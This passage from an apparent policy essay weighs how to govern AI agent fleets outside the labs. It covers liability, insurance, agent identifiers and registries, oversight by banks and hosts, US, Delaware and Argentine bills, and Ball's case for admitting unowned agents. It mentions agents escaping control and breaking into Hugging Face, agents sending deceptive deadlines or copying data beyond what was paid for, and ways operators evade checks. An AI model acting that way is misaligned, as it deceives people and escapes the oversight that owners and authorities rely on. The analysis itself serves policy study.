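Compulsory insurance would help with operators who cannot pay. An insurer that covered Pellworth's whole €5 million risk would have to charge at least €50,000 a year on average, so it could offer Pellworth a large discount for buying the €10,000 precaution. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect logs and test the stop procedure, which no public authority currently does for Pellworth.

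The congressional panel that Keith covered discussed a scheme for catastrophic AI risks modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Each reactor owner buys private insurance, all owners contribute to a second layer of cover after a serious accident, and the law limits their total liability. The model suits a few large companies better than thousands of small ones, because AI agents are easier to hide than reactors.

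Car insurance may be a closer comparison. In Britain, insurers jointly fund a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay the victims of anonymous fleets, but careful operators would be paying for harm done by criminals, who would pay nothing. Insurers would also have little past data for pricing the risk. If thousands of fleets ran the same faulty model or skill, many claims could arrive in the same week.

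Making developers share the liability would give victims another party to sue. Barnes & Thornburg report that Blackburn's draft would impose joint and several liability when a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm. A victim could then recover the whole loss from whichever company had the money, and that company could try to recover a share from the other. The draft would treat a deployer that substantially modified a system as a developer, so Pellworth would probably be liable for its altered model as both developer and deployer.

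The AI LEAD Act instead directs its main product claims at developers. According to Mondaq, a deployer would become liable for deliberate misuse or for substantial changes the developer had not authorised. Pellworth might escape the rule on changes, because many open-weight licences expressly allow users to alter the model. A deployer that was not independently liable could also ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach. This would give operators a reason to choose models from developers that victims could sue. The bill's text, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* page, also includes a title on registering foreign providers of AI systems.

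Shared liability makes most sense when the fault was already in the model and the developer could have prevented it. It is harder to justify when the developer gave away the weights and the operator later removed the safeguards. Keith notes the panel's concern that liability is hard to establish after several parties have modified an open-source model. A developer that had to pay for every altered copy might stop publishing weights, and Pellworth's careful competitors would then lose a cheap model because of Pellworth's changes.

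## The view that oversight belongs with the services agents depend on

Liability and insurance do little to help a victim who can't find the operator. No lab or model host can observe Pellworth's fleet, but the firm still depends on outsiders such as its email provider, bank, broker and the websites its agents visit. Some researchers and legislators want companies like these to do much of the overseeing.

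Their case rests partly on there being far fewer services than fleets. Suppose a country has 10,000 fleets that use fifty banks between them. An authority that wanted a responsible person behind every fleet could look for 10,000 operators, many of whom don't want to be found, or write to the fifty banks, which it already supervises. The banks could apply the same rule to every fleet, whoever made its model. They could also act early, because a bank can hold a suspicious payment the same afternoon, while a court may take years to award damages for it.

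*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared rules outside an agent that shape what it can do to others. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on anyone who drives, and compares a model's safety training to driver training, which improves the driver.

### How the idea developed

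Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worked on the idea in three papers with different co-authors. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wanted governments and the public to know who uses agents, where, how and why. They considered attaching identifiers to an agent's actions, monitoring agents in real time, and storing logs. Most of this work would fall to companies that run agents for customers, because they already see the agents' inputs and outputs.

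But the paper noted that some people would download a model and run it themselves, perhaps to avoid detection. For these cases, it suggested oversight through the companies that rent out computing power and those whose tools and websites agents use. A bank, for example, might refuse an agent that had no identifier from a source the bank trusted.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, chose to assign identifiers to instances. An instance is roughly one user's conversation with a system, together with its history. Two Pellworth agents may share a model, but if one has read an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions, only that one is dangerous, and the model's name would not distinguish them.

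In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts several subagents to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each subagent's identifier, which links back to the agent that created it. When victims complain, the police follow the links to the original agent and its user. The researchers admit that the police could probably get there by tracing internet addresses, so here the identifiers might only save time.

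An identifier is also useless if anyone can fake it. The paper suggests encrypted connections to stop people altering identifiers in transit, digital signatures to stop them issuing identifiers in someone else's name, and a cryptographic link to the agent's output to stop them attaching a genuine identifier to the wrong agent.

The 2025 paper added "identity binding", which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A licence plate does this for a car. Other drivers learn very little from the plate, but the authorities can use it to look up the owner.

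### The identifier that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose

Gillian Hadfield, a senior author of the 2025 paper, co-hosted a workshop in August 2026 that produced a more concrete design. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, each agent registers with a third party, which links it to its principal, the legal person on whose behalf it acts. The agent then receives "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers", which don't reveal the principal's name. It uses a different identifier with each business, so two businesses can't track it by comparing records.

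The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, which would normally list the models it uses, the tests they have been through, the company that provides the agent, its principal, what it may do, and who gave permission. A business that deals with the agent could ignore the profile, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular items. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process after the agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start with existing and proposed technical standards, without a new law or agency.

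*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) would add a trusted registry's suffix to an agent's existing internet name, so that other software could see who vouches for it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) would have the model's vendor trace an agent to its owner through distinctive markers, without universal registration. This would not help with a model that no vendor monitors.

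### One purchase, from registration to complaint

Suppose a firm, Pellworth, wants an agent to buy contact details for cafés. In May an employee registers the agent and sends the registry Pellworth's company papers. The agent's profile shows that it runs on an altered open-weight model, that nobody has tested the altered version, and that the sales manager lets it spend up to €1,000 a day.

In June the agent finds a list of 5,000 cafés for €900. It presents an identifier that it uses only with this seller. The seller might not have checked a €10 order, but for €900 it asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may spend that much. The registry confirms both without giving Pellworth's name. The seller does not ask about tests, though the answer might have deterred it. The agent pays, receives a login and downloads the list.

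In July the seller notices that someone has used the login to copy another 40,000 records. Its logs show the agent's identifier on every request. It blocks the identifier at once, then uses the logs to get a court order. The escrow holder releases Pellworth's name, and the seller claims €7,200, the price of the records at 18 cents each.

The seller might also have found Pellworth through the payment. An identifier would help more when there is no payment to trace. If the matplotlib project's website had required one, Scott Shambaugh would have had somewhere to send his complaint.

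The identifier would not prove that Pellworth was at fault, since a thief might have used the agent's credentials. In their paper on identifiers, Chan and colleagues warn investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive, because an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the system failed. The profile may also be out of date, since it described the agent in May and by July the agent could have written itself a skill for collecting data in bulk.

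Pairwise identifiers protect the privacy of honest operators, but they also make patterns harder to see. If the agent had copied records from ten sellers, each would have seen a different identifier. Only the registry could have linked the ten incidents, and only if every seller had reported its own.

### What copying, forking and merging do to identity

Unlike a person, an agent is largely a set of files that its operator can duplicate, so some obvious labels can't identify it uniquely. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release share a model hash, a short code computed from the model's weights, so all 400 of Pellworth's agents would have the same one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that if someone copies an agent's folder to two servers, both copies have the same serial number, and concludes that a record must also show where an agent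 came from and who had the authority to change it.

The table combines that paper's rules with those in the 2024 paper on identifiers, which covers merged agents.

| Event | Example at Pellworth | What happens to the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The office computer reboots overnight | The agent keeps it |
| Migration | An agent moves to a rented server | The agent keeps it if the move was authorised and checks confirm the result |
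| Copying | Ten copies of a buying agent run at once | The copies share a history, and only coordination can keep one of them in charge |
| Forking | A copy goes to another firm, which runs it separately | The copy needs a new identity |
| Merging | A new agent combines two existing ones | The new agent gets its own identity, with links to both |

Copying an agent can multiply its permissions. If the buying agent may spend €1,000 a day and its ten copies present the same permission, the copies can spend €10,000 a day together. A payment company could count all their spending against one limit, but only if the record showed that they were copies. Merging agents can create a permission that nobody intended. Suppose one agent may read customers' payment histories and another may write to customers. An agent made by merging the two could threaten late payers, though no employee had approved that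 job.

The links between agents are also easy to break, because a user can paste an old agent's notes into a new one and start again with a clean record. The 2024 paper suggests that a company running both agents could look for similarities in what the user typed, but recommends such intrusive checks only for high-stakes uses.

Registration may also be too slow for some agents. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works for agents that last 20 years and for agents that last 20 milliseconds. If a registry took one second to issue an identifier, that would be fifty times the short-lived agent's lifespan. Such agents would probably have to use their parent agent's identifier.

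### Customer checks by computing providers

A company that rents out servers could look for customers who run very large numbers of agents, which use a lot of computing power. In the research paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that the company could then ask these customers to prove that they use measures such as identifiers or logs. They draw on a 2023 research proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that computing providers adopt "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that banks carry out.

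The method suits giant fleets better than small ones. Pellworth's 400 agents share one model and spend much of their time waiting for replies, so they might need only a few graphics cards. On a rented server, the fleet could look like any small firm's software. A host that sells ready-made agent servers, as Tencent Cloud does for OpenClaw, would have an easier task because it knows the customer plans to run agents.

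### Payment limits and account freezes

Banks already have to identify their customers, and they monitor transactions and suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. New payment protocols also give agents a standard way to pay. Hadfield and colleagues worry that, even with these protocols, an agent might accumulate money faster than regulators could react, either on a criminal's orders or, in future, of its own accord. The options they discuss include compliance checks before an agent may pay for anything, limits on the kinds of transactions agents can make, and agreed procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They don't set amounts or say who would order a freeze.

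If one of Pellworth's trading agents began to behave strangely and the bank couldn't tell which one, it could freeze the firm's account, but that would also stop the wages of ten people. Giving each agent its own account and identifier would let the bank stop one without affecting the others. The firm would also need a quick way to appeal, since a small business wrongly cut off from its money might not survive a month.

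### Websites and skill marketplaces

Websites already put a lot of effort into telling people from software. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, that put the non-human share of internet traffic above half. CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to keep software out, are unreliable. Logins and API keys identify an account, not the agent using it. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August that when people share their own credentials with an agent, it becomes hard to tell who acted.

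The 2025 paper on infrastructure proposes "agent channels", separate ways for agents to access a service. A booking site could offer agents a simpler interface and faster service, and require an identifier in return. If a harmful message began to spread from agent to agent, the site could close that channel and keep the human one open. But Chan and colleagues warn that the opportunity may not last, because agents will have less reason to use a channel with extra rules once they can easily use ordinary web pages.

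A skill marketplace could protect many fleets, because removing a malicious skill stops every operator from installing it there. This control was still weak on ClawHub in early 2026. If an agent's profile listed its skills as well as its models, a bank could refuse agents that used a skill known to steal passwords. Neither measure would catch Pellworth's false deadlines, because its own agents wrote the skill involved and it never passed through a marketplace.

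### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on common standards for much of this. In early 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to plan how agents should be built, secured and trusted, PYMNTS reported. A separate NIST project deals with agent identity. In that project's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, and how to cancel an agent's cryptographic keys.

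NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST says that today's standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

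The principles are guidance, so Pellworth may ignore them, but a bank that adopted them could make them a condition of service. NIST's advice on incidents, published with two security agencies on 16 October, applies less directly to Pellworth. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

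### Senator Warner's bill and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create an official register. Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It is partly a competition law, and would require large online platforms to let consumers send agents to act for them on the same terms as the consumers themselves. The draft defined these platforms as services with more than 50 million American users a month, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. A shopping site of that size could no longer simply block another company's agent, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's.

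In return, companies that provide these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They would have to avoid self-dealing, follow the user's instructions and keep auditable records, and the FTC could remove those that didn't comply from the register, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The June draft also required providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. But the FTC could not stop platforms from dealing with a provider that didn't meet the requirements, according to CyberScoop.

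Registration would therefore give access to the big platforms, but it would not be required for running agents. Pellworth's agents work for Pellworth, not for consumers, and reach shops by email, so the bill would probably not cover them. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not address agents that take over a user's browser and act as the user, or establish who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. The bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

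Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported the bill on 3 September, and Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September. Gottheimer said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

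The bill does much less than that. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, NIST would write standards and guidance to help organisations find the agents on their own networks, verify who built and runs them, monitor them, and cut off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. Nobody would have to license a private fleet. The guidance might help a hospital notice a Pellworth agent inside its systems, but it wouldn't help a shopkeeper who received a misleading email. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and the network company Infoblox support the bill, and both could gain business from standards built on domain names.

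### How operators could avoid the checks

Under Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu's design, a business may skip the check, and a seller who wants an order has little reason to carry it out. Unregistered agents could deal with the businesses that don't check. In response, Chan and his co-authors point to HTTPS, the secure connection that most websites now use. No central authority enforced it, but browsers began to warn people about sites without it. They would also let governments require identifiers for consequential services, such as large financial transactions. Hadfield and colleagues also want stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or make biological materials. These answers are convincing for banks but less so for email, because a shopkeeper can read Pellworth's letter even if no one has checked the sender.

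Operators can also lend identifiers, steal them, or pass their agents off as people. In their 2024 paper on identifiers, Chan and colleagues suggest users may hesitate to lend an identifier because the borrower could ruin its reputation. That risk may restrain an established firm, but a criminal who registers through a hired stranger has no reputation to protect. An operator could also keep the identifier and use it to buy something for someone else, as adults buy alcohol for minors. Chan and colleagues consider this hard to track or prevent.

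Cryptocurrency would let an agent avoid banks. Hadfield and colleagues concede that it has no identity layer, no real barrier to entry and no way to reverse payments, and that strict rules on ordinary payments might drive agents towards it. They think identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to apply evenly, and suggest that AI companies instead start by training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it. Oversight would then depend on the labs again, and an operator who has the weights can train away that refusal like any other.

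An operator that owns its hardware, as Pellworth does, has no computing provider to check it, so the services its agents use would have to do all the checking. Honest people who run their own agents would then need an easy way to get identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* points to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues website certificates automatically. But a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a website, not who they are or whether they are honest. A registry that had to establish legal identity would need slower and more expensive checks.

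Foreign hosts can ignore another country's rules, but a German bank can still refuse an agent that runs on a server in a lenient country. The bank would have to decide which foreign registries to trust, since some might register anyone who paid. The record of website certification is discouraging. The American company TRUSTe, now TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. Chan and colleagues describe the case in their infrastructure paper and suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose their methods.

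A self-sovereign agent may have no principal to register, so services that required one would have to turn it away. Dean Ball has made a separate proposal for unowned agents, and Argentina's Congress is considering a form of company that humans would own but agents would run. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that holding someone accountable requires giving agents legal personhood, and they warn that people might use personhood to shift liability onto an agent.

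### Privacy and the burden on people

The companies best placed to monitor agents could also monitor the people who use them. An agent that shops, books doctors' appointments and answers letters leaves a detailed record of someone's life. A few computing providers dominate the market, and Chan and colleagues warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that monitoring those providers' customers would therefore amount to monitoring much of society. Governments could demand the data, and thieves could steal it. Whistleblowers might stay silent if they feared someone could trace their agents.

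The main reply to privacy concerns is to collect less information. Pairwise identifiers and escrow keep names out of ordinary transactions, and *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes giving investigators only the detail they need. An escrow holder with millions of names would still be an obvious target for hackers.

Oversight by services would also burden people who use no agents. If websites treat every visitor as a possible agent, people will have to keep proving that they are human, and those without suitable documents or a recent phone may fail. Hadfield and colleagues accept that identity systems can create this friction and want to minimise it.

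Strict requirements could also push small operators towards a few approved suppliers. Someone who needed an agent in a language those suppliers served badly would have no alternative. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests beginning with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers for only a limited number of risky services, and perhaps confining legal duties to businesses above a certain size. Pellworth, which has ten employees and 400 agents, would probably be exempt if the law measured size by staff.

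## The view that general law, defence and adaptation are the better course

Identity checks would burden honest people and small firms, which is one reason to doubt that fleets need rules of their own. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, and Dean Ball all oppose broad bans and accept open-weight models, but their arguments are quite different. Kapoor and Narayanan think society can absorb AI's harms much as it absorbed the internet's, through ordinary law and better security. Ball, who also co-wrote the case for regulating a few large companies, is much less calm. In "On the Loose", a September 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that agents nobody owns are coming whatever governments do, and compares their arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem.

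### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes resilience its main answer to catastrophic risk. Resilience means the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, a hospital that can restore last night's records is better protected against attackers, whichever AI model they use.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* defends this view. It calls a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

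The essay discusses limits on what AI companies may release, but its criteria also help in judging rules for operators. Suppose a country required a licence to run more than 100 agents. Pellworth would need one before it had harmed anybody, and so would every careful firm. But Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably object less if a parliament passed the rule after ordinary debate than if a government bypassed normal lawmaking and imposed it by emergency decree.

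They object to restricting access to AI mainly because they think the restriction won't last. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The core techniques for building AI, by contrast, are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind frontier ones. To enforce a real ban, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones.

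Kapoor and Narayanan give two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In the second case, the government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted those limits, and encryption now protects online banking. They acknowledge that Americans have accepted wider government powers at other times, such as when FBI surveillance grew after terrorists began to use dynamite.

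The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while diverting money and attention from securing weak computer systems. Open models can also help defenders. A hospital's security team, for example, can run a downloaded model on its own network and search its software for flaws without sending patient records to anyone. Ball, too, finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models for self-defence. But attackers can download the same models, so the argument depends on defenders gaining at least as much from them as attackers do.

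On this view, Pellworth's fleet would not need a licence. Consumer protection law would deal with the false deadlines, and shopkeepers would get better at spotting them. A shopkeeper's own agent could notice, for instance, that Pellworth's "last day" offer had also arrived on Monday and Tuesday.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from tools that search software for flaws automatically. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. For years such tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than outsiders do.

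Fuzzers are an imperfect comparison for agents because a fuzzer only finds a fault, and somebody still has to turn it into a break-in. The agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign found faults and exploited them within a few hours. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful. When viruses and worms first spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

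Cheap agents may also change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small shop succeeds one time in twenty and brings in €2,000, an average of €100 per attempt. The attack isn't worthwhile if each attempt takes €500 of a criminal's time, but if an agent can make the attempt for €5, every shop in the country becomes worth trying. Better security might cut the success rate to one in 500, which would reduce the average gain to €4, less than the cost of an attempt.

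In this invented example, cheap defence could cancel out cheap attack, but each shop would have to install the defence, while a single attacker could try them all. Large software companies may well gain more from agents than their attackers do. Small organisations probably won't unless someone protects them automatically, such as a supplier that updates every customer's software overnight.

Biological attacks give defenders more time, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures closely resemble the service-based oversight that Hadfield and her colleagues propose, and somebody would have to make suppliers carry them out.

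### Whether adaptation is fast enough

Part of Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory weakens their argument here. They expect AI to change the labour market slowly, because organisations need time to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Most defenders are organisations too, so they face the same delays. An attacker, as the two researchers point out, can cause harm without going through that process. For example, a school might take a year to approve a security tool that a criminal could start using in an afternoon.

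They also say that resilience needs legislation, money, early warning and cooperation between agencies, and they call the American record so far underwhelming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an undated slide presentation, Narayanan described preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but "on track". The May essay sounds less confident, warning that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or end up taking measures that are more onerous and less effective.

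The essay makes a good case that well-funded defence would work better than a ban, but it gives little reason to expect that defence will be well funded. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some modest restrictions. They think tests before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and limits on access might help in the short run. On these points they are closer to supporters of regulating the labs than their general position suggests.

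Their argument may also stop applying if AI becomes much more capable. Kapoor (2025) and forecasters who expect much faster change agree in a joint text, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, that AI works mostly as a normal tool before strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or more. That leaves open what happens afterwards, and Ball is concerned with agents that are no longer anyone's tools.

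### Ball's case for admitting agents that nobody owns

The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control but kept running on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have switched them off. Ball expects self-sovereign agents to follow, and nobody could switch those off from a single place. Some may escape from a lab or a customer, and people may release others on purpose. Ball has met people, a few of them wealthy, who say they intend to do this. He does not welcome any of it and thinks it could go very badly for humans.

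Ball distinguishes these self-sovereign agents from rogue ones. An agent without an owner might translate documents for pay and harm nobody. He argues that if the law banned all such agents, the harmless ones would lose access to legal work and might turn to crime to pay for computing power. He compares such a ban to the war on drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse. He would instead give agents permanent identifiers, like the Social Security numbers given to American children, and would treat three cases differently.

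People could still speak anonymously. A social-media user, for example, could prove that a human had created the account without revealing which human. But Ball would require customers who rented large amounts of computing power or ordered synthetic DNA to identify themselves.

An agent would be traceable to the person it works for, and in many cases this would be compulsory. If Ball's agent ordered a book, the seller could see that the buyer was an agent acting for Ball.

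An agent with no owner would have its own identifier. It could buy and sell while it obeyed the law, but if it committed crimes, businesses could refuse to deal with it and its assets could be frozen.

Ball would limit what unowned agents may do in the physical world. He suggests that they should not normally be able to buy real estate, and that only agents connected to a responsible human should be allowed to operate equipment such as construction machinery. His example is an agent that buys the houses on his street and bulldozes them. Under his proposal, an internet-connected bulldozer would have to check which human was responsible for an agent before accepting its commands.

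Ball leaves open whether an identifier should belong to an individual agent or to every agent built on the same model. If agents shared an identifier, enough crimes by some of them could exclude all unowned agents using that model from legal trade. Ball thinks this might give the AI systems that will soon do much of the research at AI companies a reason to make their successors behave well. A shared identifier seems poorly suited to open-weight models, because a criminal could alter one copy and ruin the reputation of agents running on the original.

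Identifying individual agents avoids that problem but makes punishment easier to escape. Suppose an unowned agent has €3,000 in the bank, earns €500 a month from translation and could make €10,000 from a fraud. If the authorities froze its account and permanently shut it out of legal trade, the agent would lose the €3,000 and all its future earnings. After 14 months, those losses would equal the €10,000 it gained. If it could register again as a new agent right away, it would lose only the €3,000. Ball's incentive works only if new identities are hard to get and future income affects the agent's decisions.

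Ball's plan also goes well beyond relying on ordinary law. Both people and agents would need unique identifiers, and he thinks the effort would probably fail if the federal government led it, because Americans distrust federal identity schemes. He suggests that a company or charity that does not exist yet might have to build the system, with government as a partner.

### Companies run by agents

A business may be reluctant to trade with an unowned agent if it can't sue anyone when the agent breaks a contract. One possible answer is legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued. Bills in Delaware and Argentina would give this status to companies that agents run, without making the agents legal persons.

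Delaware is the legal home of about two-thirds of the largest American companies, so its company law matters well beyond the state. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill of the Delaware General Assembly, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company, and an AI agent would manage its business. The agent would have to record every action it took. The bill prohibits AICs only from banking.

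Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban would be unlikely to succeed, and that an AIC would give people it harmed a definite entity to bring claims against. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry on the plan.

At first, AICs could exist only in a supervised 30-month trial. A committee that includes the Secretary of State and the Attorney General would choose the participants, and the Secretary could suspend any of them immediately. Each AIC would have to tell its business partners who owned it and when its test would end. The draft allows tests only with organisations, so an AIC apparently could not sell to individuals. This might exclude many of Pellworth's small shops.

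For laws that depend on intention, the draft also presumes that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

The owner would be much better protected. Suppose Pellworth forms a Delaware subsidiary that owns an AIC, and the AIC has $200,000 and trades on financial markets. If the agent causes $5 million of damage, the victims can normally claim only what the AIC has. The subsidiary would lose that protection if it had used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if the AIC had too little capital when the harm occurred. The draft defines "wilful" broadly enough to include some violations that the owner merely should have recognised. The owner could also be liable for its own conduct.

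The owner's duty to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised might weaken the shield further, because the AIC's creditors can enforce it. A $5 million debt would leave the company far short of capital, so on one reading the owner would have to cover it. That is probably not the intention. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for companies to take part, and compared it to the one any limited liability company provides.

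Pellworth could already put its trading agents in an ordinary limited company. An AIC, if it had enough capital, would add protection against claims that the agent had acted as its owner's instrument or representative. It would also have no human manager for a victim to accuse of carelessness. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", according to WHYY's *Delaware pursues AI-run companies initiative amid reports of agents going rogue*. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

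In October James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for documents and warned that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. On 30 November the bill was still pending, with the legislature due to return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026).

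Argentina's bill is part of a replacement for the country's 1972 company law. It would recognise an "automated company", which needs no employees for its ordinary business because algorithms or AI agents do the work. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, the company would be liable, with its own assets, for damage its agents caused. La Gaceta's *Milei busca regular las empresas de IA y blockchain* adds that the company's name would have to include the word "automatizada".

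Argentina's bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules written into blockchain software. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even these would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations when it is formed. So neither Argentina's bill nor Delaware's would give a company to an agent with no humans behind it, the case that worries Ball most.

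Ricardo Nissen, who twice headed Argentina's company regulator, told senators that the bill's main purpose was to free business owners from all responsibility, according to La Nación's *Senado*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing a clearly accountable human creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei replied that a defined legal category would make such companies easier to regulate. In August the leader of his party's senators said they would change the bill to require responsible humans. In early October the bill was still in the Senate and could change again, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

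### Whether unowned agents are inevitable

Kapoor and Narayanan consider it inevitable that dangerous capabilities will become widely available. Public models have been trailing frontier ones by months, which supports their view. Ball's claim goes further, but his essay gives no example of an agent that has covered its own costs and moved between hosts without human help. He thinks frontier models may already have the necessary abilities, or will probably have them soon, but he cites no test of this. His better evidence is that people have told him they plan to release such agents, so it seems likely that somebody will at least try.

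It is much less certain how many would survive. Ball himself says that working alone may be unprofitable for agents, in which case there would be few of them. Preventing the first self-sovereign agent may be impossible, but the law could still make a large difference to how many there are.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also argue from inevitability, warning that autonomous companies will move offshore if the United States offers them no home. Some might leave, though American banks and websites could still turn them away. Delaware has a financial interest in the plan, since it gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

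A ban can be useful even if some people break it. Malicious software was probably inevitable once computers were connected, but a court still convicted Robert Morris for his internet worm. The wealthy people Ball met have money and reputations to lose, so the threat of prison might stop some of them. Ball says that releasing such agents may one day count as a crime, and his comparison with the war on drugs is an argument against excluding the agents from trade once they exist. A country could punish whoever releases an agent and still let the agent earn money legally, although those earnings would make releasing one more attractive.

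## What fleets outside the labs can do, and what they cost

Supporters of the four views disagree about three questions of fact: how capable fleets outside the labs are, whether these fleets stay as safe as the models they start from, and whether anyone can enforce rules on them. The case for regulating only the labs holds only if dangerous abilities appear in the labs well before a small operator can get them, while Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restrictions holds only if that head start is short. Both cases therefore depend first on how capable the fleets are.

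### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored about 152, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 five months earlier. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so any lag in months is approximate.

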